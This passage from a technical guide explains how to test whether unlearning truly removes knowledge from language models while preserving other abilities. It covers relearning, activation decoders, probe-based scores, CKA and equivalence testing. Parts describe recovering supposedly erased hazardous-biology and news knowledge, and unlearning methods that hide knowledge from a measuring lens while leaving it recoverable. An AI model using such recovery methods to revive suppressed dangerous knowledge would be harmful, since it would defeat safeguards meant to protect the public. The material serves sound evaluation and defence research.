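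On the hazardous-biology questions, RMU had done better than NPO on a multiple-choice test, and earlier work had found that it resisted linear probes. Yet the decoders extracted considerably more from it. To explain this, the researchers argue that a model can fail a multiple-choice question because its ranking of a few options has changed at one position, while its activations still support a full written answer.

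The paper does not include decoders trained on a model that was never taught the forget set. Its reference model for TOFU and the news articles is the original, which learned both the forget and retain sets, so it is unclear how much of the recovered text the decoder could have produced without any knowledge stored in the model. Training on forget answers teaches the decoder their format, common words and typical content, and TOFU answers are partly predictable anyway. The paper also describes splitting the data by question rather than by author, so the decoder may learn about an author from some questions and use that on the others. Long verbatim passages of news are harder to explain this way than short answers about an author's genre.

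*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a related concern. Its results suggest that a model describing another model's activations in words may draw on its own knowledge rather than on the activations. A decoder copied from an output layer has less knowledge of its own, but it still has many trainable weights.

To check whether knowledge survived unlearning, a tester would train the same decoder on a never-taught model, using the same questions and keeping all questions about each author in either the training set or the test set. If the decoder recovered 30% of the answers from the unlearned model and 25% from the never-taught one, only the five-point difference would be evidence of surviving knowledge.

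The researchers also propose an unlearning method, PARS, that trains the model to make such decoders fail. After brief relearning, PARS models reproduced less of the forgotten news text than NPO models (26.8 against 41.5 on a measure of overlap), but the two methods tied on TOFU. One of the reported successes looks more like over-suppression. On a membership-inference score based on each text's least likely tokens, the original model scored −1.8, four other methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. The researchers treat lower scores as better, but the right target is the never-taught model's score, and there is no obvious reason why a model that had never seen the text would assign it such a low probability.

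### Forecasting how easily knowledge returns

Relearning takes time and has to be repeated for each model, so a measure that predicts its result would be useful. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called J-Access. It takes questions that point to a forgotten author without naming them and keeps only those where the model's answer doesn't name the author either. For these, it checks whether part of the author's name is among the ten most likely tokens at any of several middle and late layers.

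To decode these layers, J-Access uses a Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in a later activation changes when each number in an earlier one changes. Song and colleagues average this matrix over ordinary text to get J_ℓ for layer ℓ, and calculate the token scores as

z = W_U Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the final normalisation, as in the logit lens. The added factor J_ℓ estimates how the later layers would transform the activation. The final score is a position, with 0 for the never-taught model and 1 for the original. If the name appears for 40% of the questions in the unlearned model, 10% in the never-taught one and 60% in the original, J-Access is 0.6.

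Song and colleagues computed this score for 398 public models unlearned on TOFU with eight methods. The score was above the never-taught level in 85% of the models, and the median was 0.69. NPO had the lowest median of the eight methods, 0.00, while RMU's was 0.88. This fits Kaleem's logit-lens results, where NPO fell below the never-taught level and RMU left a trace of the knowledge.

They then fine-tuned a sample of the models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others, giving the never-taught model the same training. Models with a higher J-Access recovered in fewer steps (a rank correlation of −0.70) and recovered more facts, although the second correlation was only 0.35. A version of the score based on words from the answers as well as names had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of facts recovered, when calculated within each method and pooled. The correlation for the main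 score was only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, which are the models a developer is most likely to release.

J-Access can't predict which facts will return. Its AUROC for separating facts that returned from those that didn't was 0.50 to 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.58 for the model's own probability of the answer. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a retrieval route shared by many facts, so relearning facts about a few authors restores access to the rest. If so, J-Access measures the state of the shared route rather than of any one fact.

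It also stops working as a measure once a method trains against it. Song and colleagues added a penalty for high scores to the unlearning objective and compared the resulting models with ordinary gradient difference models. The third column shows the Unlearning Depth Score of Lee and colleagues, where 1 means the knowledge was erased.

| Model | J-Access | Unlearning Depth Score | Facts revived by relearning |
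|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Strongest penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, deep erasure | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, shallow erasure | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |

The penalty lowered J-Access and made the facts easier to revive, while the patching score hardly changed. Training had hidden the names from the lens without removing them. A tester should therefore find out which measures an unlearning method used in training and judge the method by different ones. For PARS, this means giving more weight to relearning than to the decoders it trained against.

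The last two rows also show that the method doesn't determine how deep the erasure goes. The same was true of RMU, where no facts were revived in a deep version and 69.5% were revived in a shallow one. Kaleem's RMU result comes from one configuration at the earliest qualifying step, so it may not hold for RMU in general.

### Working without a never-taught model

With invented facts, the tester can avoid training a never-taught reference if they still have the base model from before those facts were taught. Yang and Yeung compare the unlearned model's loss with the base model's on each forget fact and on each fact in a never-taught control set:

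Δ = loss_unlearned − loss_base

General damage should raise Δ for both kinds of fact. If Δ is −3.0 for the forget facts and −0.5 for the control facts, the unlearned model still contains some knowledge of the forget facts in particular. In a final check on held-out phrasings, this test flagged the taught model in all 45 cases and cleared the never-taught reference in 44.

The control set has to be large enough for the test to work at all. Yang and Yeung rank the Δ values of m forget facts and n control facts together, and the smallest p-value this can produce is

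1 / C(m + n, m)

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. With four facts of each kind, it is 1/70, or 0.014. But they were testing up to 20 unlearned models at a time, and their correction for multiple tests required a p-value of at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025, before it would reject any of them. No model could have failed, however much it remembered. With 16 control facts, the smallest p-value is 1/4,845, or about 0.0002, and the test rejected 498 of 820 models. Control facts are cheap to add because no model has to learn them.

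Passing this test does not prove that the knowledge was removed. Only 28% of the 322 models that passed counted as equivalent to the never-learned level, with a tolerance of 0.93 nats. The test also assumes that nobody could infer the forget facts from what the model retains. Every candidate failed on TOFU, where the answers are partly predictable.

Natural knowledge has no such base model. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) use invented subjects as examples of what a model hasn't learned. For each question, they take the model's activation and subtract its activation for a version without identifying names. They expect these differences to point in similar directions for a subject the model has learned and to scatter for one it hasn't. In all ten models they tested, the differences clustered more tightly for questions about Harry Potter than for questions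 about TOFU's invented authors.

In this comparison, the questions differ as well as the model's knowledge. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, since the dataset has 20 questions for each. The TOFU differences might therefore scatter more even in a model that knew every author. A fairer test would put the same questions to models that were taught about the authors and models that never were.

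## Testing whether the retain domain was preserved

A model can pass every test on the forget set either because the intervention removed the target facts or because it damaged the model so much that few facts of any kind survive. To determine which happened, the tester repeats the measurements on material the intervention should have left alone.

### The procedure

The tester needs the original model, the altered model at the matched operating point and, if possible, a never-taught reference. The reference shows how much the retain side changes merely because the forget data was missing from training. The work has five steps:

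1. Ask the models about near, far and never-taught items, in phrasings that the intervention's training data did not contain. Record each answer and the probability of the correct one.
2. Refit answer probes for the near and far facts, at the layer chosen on the original model and with the same folds.
3. Compare the models' activations on the same prompts at every layer, using drift and CKA.
4. Ask questions that mix forget and retain content.
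5. Have the models write free text on retain subjects, and read it.

The first two steps are most useful together. In the made-up example below, a developer has tried to remove a model's knowledge of the Challenger disaster. Each question asks which decade an event happened in, and chance accuracy is 10%.

| Items | Right answers before | Right answers after | Answer probe before | Answer probe after |
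|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near: other spaceflight events | 80% | 52% | 71% | 69% |
| Far: first performances of operas | 78% | 76% | 70% | 70% |
| Never-taught: invented events | 10% | 1% | 10% | 11% |

Accuracy on the near items fell by 28 points, so the intervention did not spare everything else, as the far items alone would suggest. The probe's accuracy hardly changed, so the model still encodes most of the near facts but has stopped giving them. If the probe had failed too, the facts might be gone or the layer badly damaged. The model had no knowledge of the invented events to lose, so the fall from 10% to 1% means it has largely stopped answering such questions with a decade.

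### What drift and CKA measure

Relative drift is the distance an activation moves, divided by its original length. For an item x at layer ℓ,

d_ℓ(x) = ‖h_new − h_old‖ / ‖h_old‖

where h_old and h_new are the activations before and after the intervention. The tester averages d over all the items in a set. A value of 0 means that nothing moved, and 1 means that the activation moved by its own length.

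To calculate CKA (centred kernel alignment), the tester puts the original activations into a matrix X with one row per item, puts the altered ones into Y, and subtracts the mean from each column. The entry in row i and column j of XXᵀ is then the dot product of items i and j, so the matrix records how each item relates to every other. CKA measures how well the two matrices agree:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

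The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A CKA of 1 means the arrangements are identical apart from a shift, a rotation or a uniform change of scale.

A small example shows what each measure can miss. Suppose four retain items have the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), where the first number encodes the question's subject and the second encodes whether the answer is yes or no.

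| Change to the activations | Relative drift | CKA | Can a refitted probe find the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the second number to zero | 0.10 | 1.00 | no |
| Add (0, 20) to every activation | 1.99 | 1.00 | yes |
| Swap the two numbers | 1.41 | 1.00 | yes |

The only change that destroys the answers has the smallest drift, and CKA doesn't detect it, because the second number accounts for very little of the variation between items. The other two changes preserve the answers, though they could still stop the model from giving them if later layers depend on the old format. Drift and CKA need no labelled answers, and they help the tester find the layers an intervention altered. The tester needs answer probes and the model's own answers to learn whether those layers still hold the retain facts.

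### How much similarity to expect

A CKA score is hard to interpret without knowing what an undamaged model would score. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) measured this on image classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They trained ten networks from scratch without one category of CIFAR-10 and compared unlearned networks with these ten.

They examined four layers. In the first three, the original network, which had unlearned nothing, still had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one. A tester would therefore see a high score in an early layer whether unlearning was perfect or had not happened at all. The forget pictures clearly separated the networks only at the last layer before the output, where CKA with a retrained network was 0.58 for the original and 0.80 for another retrained network. Language models may differ, so the tester should compute CKA between the original model and one never taught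 the forget material at each layer, and ignore layers where the two are almost identical.

For the retain pictures at that last layer, pairs of retrained networks scored between 0.914 and 0.936. The original scored 0.916, within that range, as expected for an undamaged network. The unlearning methods varied much more. The last two columns below compare the shift in the average retain activation with the shift that retraining causes. A cosine of 1 means the two shifts have the same direction, and a size of 1 means they are equally large.

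| Network | Retain accuracy | Retain CKA | Cosine with retraining's shift | Size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another retrained network | 98.7% | 0.926 | 0.54 | – |
| POUR-P | 98.4% | 0.915 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| SSD | 97.4% | 0.897 | −0.34 | 2.6 |
| SCRUB | 99.0% | 0.819 | −0.28 | 4.6 |
| UNSIR | 27.6% | 0.044 | 0.14 | 7.3 |

UNSIR severely damaged the network, as every column shows. SCRUB is harder to judge. Its retain accuracy is slightly above the original's 98.4%, but its retain activations moved 4.6 times as far as retraining would have moved them, and partly in the opposite direction. The accuracy shows that the output layer can still classify the images, and because retraining would move the activations only a short distance, SCRUB's shift may still be small.

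Some evidence suggests that the shift matters. When Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on five forget pictures until they recognised the category again, SCRUB's retain accuracy fell to 0% within five passes through the data. The retrained networks that recognised the category again took at least 44 passes and kept 36 to 58%. But SSD, whose retain activations had also moved the wrong way, kept 79 to 83%, so the shift doesn't reliably predict this loss of retain accuracy.

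The choice of reference matters more on the forget side. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) computes CKA separately for forget and retain data, against both the original network and a retrained one. When no retrained network is available, it scores forgetting as 1 minus the CKA with the original, which rewards moving the forget activations as far as possible. With the CKA of 0.58 that Yong and colleagues measured, a retrained network would score only 0.42, while a network with completely scrambled forget activations would score 1. Comparison with the original is safer on the retain side, because the aim there is to change little.

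### Why a high drift ratio is weak evidence

Dividing the drift on the forget set by the drift on the retain set gives an unreliable measure of selectivity. The ratio doesn't reflect the size of the movement, since drifts of 0.003 and 0.001 give the same result as drifts of 0.6 and 0.2. Drift also measures how far activations moved, not what information changed. And some methods produce a high ratio by design. RMU trains the model to move its forget activations and keep its retain activations in place, so a high ratio after RMU mostly confirms that the training worked as intended.

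Kaleem tested a rule of this kind, taken from an earlier, unpublished version of the same study, on models and edits whose effects were already known. The rule counted a change as specific to the forget set only if activations for the forget people had moved at least 1.5 times as far from the taught model's activations as those for the never-taught control people.

| Model or edit | State of the forget facts | Drift ratio | Verdict of the rule |
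|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE, GPT-2 | no linear information left | 1.08–1.40 | rejects |
| LEACE, Qwen3, layers 14 and 19 | no linear information left | 1.45 | rejects |
| LEACE, Qwen3, layer 21 upwards | no linear information left | 1.56–1.83 | accepts |
| Never-taught model, GPT-2 | never learned | 1.02–1.26 | rejects |
| Suppressed model, Qwen3, last layer | present in the lower layers | 1.60 | accepts |

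On GPT-2, the rule rejects LEACE at every layer even though the erasure worked, probably because LEACE deletes the same directions from every activation it edits. The control people's activations therefore move almost as far as the forget people's, even though the control activations held no city facts. The rule also accepts a suppressed Qwen3 model that still held every fact.

The rule also fails if it is meant only to detect whether a change is specific to the forget people, as the suppressed model's change was. It rejects all three NPO runs on Qwen3 (ratios of 1.04 to 1.24), although the probability of the right city fell much further for forget people than for control people in each. It would also reject perfect unlearning on GPT-2, because a model identical to the never-taught one would have the same ratio, which is at most 1.26. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help on GPT-2, because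 the ratios for LEACE, NPO and the never-taught model overlap.

### Separating general damage from forget-specific change

The control people are more useful when the tester measures what happened to their answers. For each person, let

Δ = ln p_altered − ln p_reference

where p is the probability of the correct city, first in the altered model and then in the never-taught reference. The average of Δ over the control people is the general damage, G. The average over the forget people is the total change, F. The forget-specific change is what remains:

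S = F − G

The over-suppression results gave this split for the first NPO runs and RMU. The table below adds the other NPO runs, along with 95% intervals that Kaleem calculated by resampling people.

| Model | General damage (control minus reference) | Forget-specific change (forget minus control) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, NPO, run 1 | −15.9 (−19.2 to −12.4) | −7.8 (−13.0 to −2.8) | −23.7 |
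| GPT-2, NPO, run 2 | −16.8 (−20.7 to −12.9) | −9.7 (−15.5 to −3.9) | −26.5 |
| Qwen3, NPO, run 1 | −11.4 (−14.9 to −7.9) | −26.2 (−33.5 to −18.2) | −37.6 |
| Qwen3, NPO, run 2 | −14.6 (−19.4 to −10.0) | −31.5 (−39.3 to −23.0) | −46.1 |
| Qwen3, NPO, run 3 | −10.0 (−13.8 to −6.2) | −13.2 (−18.8 to −7.2) | −23.2 |
| Qwen3, RMU | −1.2 (−3.9 to 1.5) | −6.7 (−8.9 to −4.5) | −7.8 |

Every interval for the forget-specific change excludes zero, so all six models respond differently to the forget people than to strangers. Every NPO run also did general damage, which makes up 30 to 43% of the total on Qwen3 and more than 60% on GPT-2. These models had still met Kaleem's limits on retain accuracy and perplexity. Unlike the control people, the retain people were in the training data that protected them.

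RMU's interval for general damage includes zero, but it also includes a fall of 3.9 nats, which would divide the probability of an answer by about 50, so this doesn't rule out serious damage. Showing that the damage is negligible requires an equivalence test.

"Damage" may also be too strong for some of the change, because NPO may only have taught the model not to name a city for any unfamiliar person. A developer might not mind that, but it is still a side effect, and the never-taught model doesn't behave that way.

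The subtraction assumes that general damage lowers the scores of the forget and control people's answers by the same amount. This may be wrong, because the taught model had learned the forget facts and gave them very high probabilities. It had also learned the retain people's cities, so these offer a check, but the tester should measure their change in log-odds. If the model gives a retain answer a probability of 99.99%, its log-odds are 9.2. Lowering them by 5 leaves a probability of 98.5%, so the answer is still right and its log-probability has fallen by only 0.015 nats. The same drop in log-odds would lower the log-probability of a very unlikely answer by almost 5 nats. Accuracy and log-probability can therefore make high-probability retain facts look unaffected when the model is much closer to getting them wrong.

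### Why damage spreads to the retain domain

The simplest explanation is that forget and retain answers depend on some of the same internal mechanisms. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* gives a small example in which unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Italy is Rome" about 75% as strongly. The effect was somewhat stronger for countries closer to France and very weak in languages with a different alphabet. The report suggests that the model mostly stopped understanding the English word "capital" in this context. It also argues that the usual remedy, further training on a retain set, is inefficient and misses some of the damage. If so, a tester who scores only the kinds of fact that the training repaired will miss the same damage.

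*RepSelect* measures the overlap between forget and retain activations by finding the principal components of the forget activations, the directions along which they vary most, and calculating how much the retain activations vary along them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 components of the hazardous-biology text accounted for 36.4% of the variance in the retain activations. The researchers decoded these directions into words and got general terms such as "virus" and "RNA" and common words such as "the". The minor components responded to specialised content, such as a technique for engineering viruses.

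Four existing unlearning methods concentrated their weight changes on the shared directions. The top 50 components accounted for 33 to 41% of the change along all the components analysed. For *RepSelect*'s own method, which suppresses the main directions before each update, the figure was about 6%. In an ablation, the same method without the suppression step exceeded the limit on damage before it could unlearn the material, which supports the claim that avoiding these directions matters.

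One measurement complicates the explanation, because the forget text varied 3.6 to 4.3 times as much as the retain text along the top components, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 times along the bottom ones. In relative terms, the top directions are therefore more characteristic of the forget text. They are shared in the sense that changing them disturbs a large absolute amount of variation in the retain text. Follow-up tests fit this reading, since the method worked better when the researchers used retain data instead of forget data to choose which directions to avoid.

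The limit on damage is also a useful model for testers, with some caution. Training stopped once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered models' next-token probabilities exceeded 0.01 on 128 passages from Wikipedia. For two equally likely outcomes, that is roughly a change from 50–50 to 57–43. The researchers found this measure less noisy than retain loss. However, an average of 0.01 could also come from a divergence of 1 on one token in a hundred. General Wikipedia text is also a far retain set, so two methods with the same score on it may have done very different amounts of damage to ordinary virology, where a tester would look because of the overlap.

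### Questions that mix forget and retain content

Separate forget and retain questions can't show what happens when both kinds of content appear together. Some real questions belong to neither set, such as whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines, because botulinum toxin is both a medicine and a potential weapon. The BLUR benchmark (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) approximates such cases by joining a forget question to a retain question. For example, one prompt combines a question about what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised with a question about the name of a kingdom in another series of novels.

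A response's score is the length of the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with the original model's answer to the retain question alone, divided by the length of that answer. A score of 1 means the response contains every word of that answer in order.

| Forget topic | Method | Retain question alone | Combined with a forget question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.31 | 0.14 |
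| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Famous people | NPO | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The scores fall by half or more in every row. The results include no combined score for the original model, so some of that fall may be unrelated to unlearning. A model answering two questions may word the second answer differently or more briefly. In one of BLUR's examples, the original model states Euler's theorem, a result in number theory, in different words when a question about norovirus comes first. A tester should therefore run the combined questions on the original model and compare its fall in score with the fall after unlearning.

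That example also shows a failure that would count against the intervention whatever the baseline. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing retain predictions, the model scattered strings of slashes and asterisks through its answer about Euler's theorem, but a reader could still follow it. When the norovirus question came first, the response contained nothing about the theorem. The model generates each word based on the preceding text, so garbled text about the forget question probably disrupts the answer that follows. Putting the retain question first in half of the prompts would test this.

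In BLUR's other test, Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in multiple-choice general-knowledge questions with a term that occurs often in the forget data. For example, "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme, became an option in an abstract algebra question. The right answer stayed the same and the new option should be easy to dismiss, but RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%.

A single forget term can trigger the disturbance that RMU trains into the activations, and attention then spreads it to the rest of the question. The SUITE results showed the same weakness when the word "Challenger" disrupted questions unrelated to the shuttle. A method that reacts to terms in this way can score well on separate sets, where those terms appear only in the forget questions, but fail when they appear in other questions.

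With gradient ascent, SCRUB and two versions of NPO, accuracy stayed within two points of the original and in some cases rose slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make forget terms improbable, which helps the model rule out the inserted option. If that is right, the result is not good evidence of preservation, since the same effect would lower accuracy whenever the forget term was the correct answer. A tester can check this by also putting forget terms in the question and in the correct option.

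### Reading what the model writes

A model can rank the options in a multiple-choice test even if it can no longer write a sentence. Perplexity under the original model, which BLUR reports for every response, detects some of this damage. On the hazardous topics, gradient ascent's output collapsed despite the median-looking scores above. Its answers had a perplexity of 108 on retain questions alone and 574 on combined ones, against about 1.4 and 2.1 for the original model. But predictable text can still be wrong. On the famous-people questions, the perplexity of gradient ascent's responses fell from 3.6 to 2.6 when the questions were combined, while their overlap with the original answer fell by more than half.

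An informal test in August 2026 of six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made to unlearn hazardous biology by a different method, found damage that benchmark accuracy had not revealed. The version unlearned with NPO wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, and so did a version unlearned with a variant of NPO. Yet the NPO version scored 54.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and the variant scored almost the same. Anyone who looked only at those scores would conclude that much of the model's knowledge had survived.

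The RMU version, which could still write, also gave poor explanations. In a small sample of biology questions that it answered correctly both before and after an attempt to recover its knowledge, 37% of its explanations contradicted the answer or made no sense, compared with about 7% for the original model. The experimenter recovered part of the lost accuracy in several of the models.

To measure coherence on the retain domain, the tester should collect answers to the same retain prompts from the original and altered models, hide which model wrote each one, and have a reader judge separately whether the answer is right and whether the explanation supports it. The answers should be long, because a model that starts well may become incoherent after a few sentences.

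Unlearning also changed how the models responded to harmful requests. The original model refused 98% of the requests in AdvBench, while a version trained to answer forget questions with "I don't know" refused none. No test of biology or general knowledge could have detected this, because such tests don't measure refusal. Similarly, Tang and Khanna's QwQ model stopped keeping secrets after training against deception, although its mathematics and general knowledge seemed intact. The retain set therefore needs prompts for the behaviours that the developer relies on, such as refusing dangerous requests, following the operator's instructions and keeping information confidential. The tester should score these separately, because a few dozen such prompts would barely affect an average over thousands of exam questions.

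## Scoring selectivity and judging the claim

A tester can combine the forget and retain results into one selectivity score. Researchers have proposed several scores, which differ in how they define change and in how much retain damage a method can offset by forgetting more. Every score also has a margin of error, which can easily be larger than the damage the tester is looking for.

### Completeness, selectivity and their harmonic mean

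Canby and colleagues score an intervention with validation probes, which they train on different data from the probes that guide the intervention. Each validation probe gives a probability for every value of a property, such as singular and plural. The distance between two sets of probabilities P and Q is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_z |P(z) − Q(z)|

It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Completeness measures how close the target property came to the intervention's goal, P*:

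completeness = 1 − TV(P_after, P*)

If the goal is to turn singular into plural, P* gives plural a probability of 1, so completeness is 0.9 when the probe gives plural 0.9 after the intervention. If the goal is to remove the property, P* gives all k values the same probability, and multiplying the distance by k/(k − 1) keeps the scale from 0 to 1. For example, a probe that still gives one of two values 0.9 is 0.4 from an even split, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

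Selectivity compares a probe's output for a property the intervention should not touch:

selectivity = 1 − TV(P_before, P_after) / m

where m is the largest distance possible from the original probabilities. If they change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), the distance is 0.2, m is 0.8 and selectivity is 0.75. Because the calculation runs item by item, changes in opposite directions can't cancel out, as they can in an average accuracy. The overall score, which Canby and colleagues call reliability, is the harmonic mean:

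reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

It is low if either part is low.

The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its best setting. FGSM, which follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe, performed best among three similar methods.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | replaces the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
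| FGSM | replaces the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. The two removal methods came last at nearly every layer.

INLP's completeness score is low compared with AlterRep's even though both use the same classifiers, and the gap could come partly from the measurement. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. An activation without number information therefore resembles nothing in the probes' training data, and the probes may respond to it unpredictably.

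To use these scores for unlearning, a tester should replace the goal of equal probabilities with the probabilities that the same kind of probe gives on a reference model never taught the target material. The tester should also add probes refitted on the altered activations, because the validation probes never train on them. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), which applies the three scores to models that generate text from left to right, also keeps altered activations out of validation probe training. Its use of a separate test split for the final scores, after all training and tuning, is worth copying.

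### Cause and isolation

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, score changes in the model's answers instead of a probe's. Suppose a tester thinks that some part of an activation encodes a city's continent:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save that part of the activation.
2. Run "Paris is in the continent of" with the saved part substituted. The answer should change to "Asia".
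3. Run "People in Paris speak" with the same substitution. The answer should still be "French".

The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute where the answer changes to the other city's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is their ordinary average:

disentangle = ½ (cause + isolation)

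Since these scores depend on the model's answers, they show that the model uses the changed information. Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama2-7B. The best method, which trains for both goals at once, scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new prompt templates. Replacing the whole activation scored about 40%.

A plain average of isolation and cause gives too high a score to an intervention with no effect. If the model answers every prompt correctly, doing nothing scores 1 on isolation and 0 on cause, for an average of 50%. Four of the eight methods scored below 50% on each test. The harmonic mean for doing nothing would be 0, so a tester who uses RAVEL's data should report isolation, cause and their harmonic mean.

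Some facts may be impossible to separate with current methods. For all five supervised methods, a city's country and language were hard to change independently, as were its latitude and longitude. Before blaming an intervention for damaging a closely related fact, a tester should check how well any method can separate the two. *SAEBench* includes such a comparison in its own version of RAVEL, where a more heavily trained method reached 0.87, so sparse autoencoders should be judged against that figure rather than against 1.

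### Scores that use domain probes

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, define a score for each layer ℓ of an image classifier:

selectivity_ℓ = (AUC_before − AUC_after) − (ACC_before − ACC_after)

AUC is the AUROC of a linear probe that separates forget from retain pictures, and ACC is the accuracy of a probe that sorts the retain pictures into their categories. The score measures how much forget information is lost, minus the damage to the retain categories.

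The right target is the score of a network retrained without the category, not the highest score, because the forget term comes from a domain probe, which can succeed even on a network that never saw the category. In a made-up example, retraining without the category lowers the AUC from 0.95 to 0.80 and leaves retain accuracy unchanged, for a score of 15 points. A method that scrambles the forget features until the AUC is 0.55 and lowers retain accuracy by 5 points scores 35. Hatami and colleagues plot the retrained network's score beside the others.

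Subtraction also lets more forgetting offset damage to retained abilities. An intervention that lowers AUC by 40 points and retain accuracy by 25 points scores 15, the same as the harmless retraining.

The score does detect methods that only change the output. A logit mask blocks the forget category at the output and alters no weights. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network, masking one category left 0% forget accuracy and 90.9% retain accuracy, compared with 0% and 90.7% for retraining. The mask's layerwise selectivity must be exactly 0, because the activations haven't changed. In *UnAct*, Abdul Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a mask came as close to retraining as any method on the standard measures. They also found that no method they tested, including their own, removed the category from the features the classifier uses.

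Targeted probe perturbation, a score in *SAEBench*, also relies on recognising topics. The tester trains one probe per class, such as one that picks out biographies of dentists. The next step is to find the autoencoder features that contribute most to that class, set them to zero and test all the probes again:

TPP = average fall in the matching probe − average fall in the other probes

If zeroing the dentist features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 30 points and the other probes' accuracy by 2, the contribution to the score is 28 points. (The published formula has the opposite sign, although the text treats higher scores as better.) The probes are the original ones, so a drop in accuracy may mean only that the information changed form. The score is also unsuitable for comparing models. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B scored higher than those trained on the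 real one, and *SAEBench* warns that probes on the two networks start from very different accuracies.

For unlearning, *SAEBench* uses a gate instead of an average, so no amount of forgetting can make up for failing the retain test. It tries 16 combinations of settings, discards any that leave accuracy on four unrelated exam subjects at 99% or below, and reports the lowest accuracy on hazardous biology among the rest. The result is optimistic because *SAEBench* picks the best of the 16 settings using the same questions that it uses to compute the score. The four retain subjects are also all far from biology.

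*SAEBench* argues against combining its measures into one number because the weights would be arbitrary and could hide tradeoffs. The same objection applies to a selectivity score. The score can help rank methods that have already passed separate forget and retain tests, but it can't replace those tests.

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this audit are illustrative. A developer has tried to remove a model's knowledge of one group of historical events. The tester has 50 forget events and 60 near retain events, with one question about each, and every answer is one of ten decades. Refitted answer probes give these accuracies:

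| | Before | After | Lower reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.10 (never-taught model) |
| Near retain | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 (chance) |

The retain side uses chance as its lower point because the never-taught model has learned the retain facts. Removal is the share of the distance to the reference that the forget score covered, and preservation is the share of above-chance accuracy that survived:

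removal = (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.62 − 0.10) = 0.81

preservation = (0.55 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.90

harmonic mean = 2 × 0.81 × 0.90 / (0.81 + 0.90) = 0.85

Very different results can produce a score of 0.85. Removal of 0.95 and preservation of 0.77 also have a harmonic mean of 0.85, but retain accuracy would then have fallen by 11.5 points instead of 5.

The margin of error is a bigger problem. If the tester treats the 60 answers before and the 60 after as independent samples, the standard error of the retain loss is

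√(0.60 × 0.40 / 60 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 60) = 0.090

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 18 points. The true change could be anything from a gain of 13 points to a loss of 23. At a loss of 23 points, preservation would be about 0.55, so the audit has not shown that the intervention preserved the near retain facts.

It also has not shown that the altered model's probe score reached the level of a model never taught the material. The altered model scores 10 points above that reference, with an interval of about 14 points either way, so the true gap could be zero or more than 20 points.

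### Testing for equivalence

Because the interval for the retain loss includes zero, many papers would report "no significant loss". But a weak test makes that result more likely, since a loss is less likely to reach significance when the tester uses fewer items. To claim preservation, the tester has to show that the loss is small.

An equivalence test does this with a margin, the largest change that would still count as preservation. The tester fixes the margin before seeing the results. With a margin of 5 points, the tester calculates a 90% interval for the change and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss of 5 points or more and one to rule out a gain of 5 points or more. If only losses matter, the tester can run the first test alone. In the audit, the 90% interval runs from a loss of 20 points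 to a gain of 10, so neither version shows preservation.

The tester should justify the margin, for example by basing it on the loss that a sham intervention causes, the difference between two never-taught models trained with different random seeds, or the loss that the model's users would notice. If the forget and retain baselines differ, the tester should also set a margin in log-odds.

Treating the two sets of answers as independent wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. What matters is how many items changed. Suppose the altered model lost b = 5 items that the original got right and gained c = 2 that it got wrong. The net loss is still 3 of 60, or 5 points, but the standard error is smaller:

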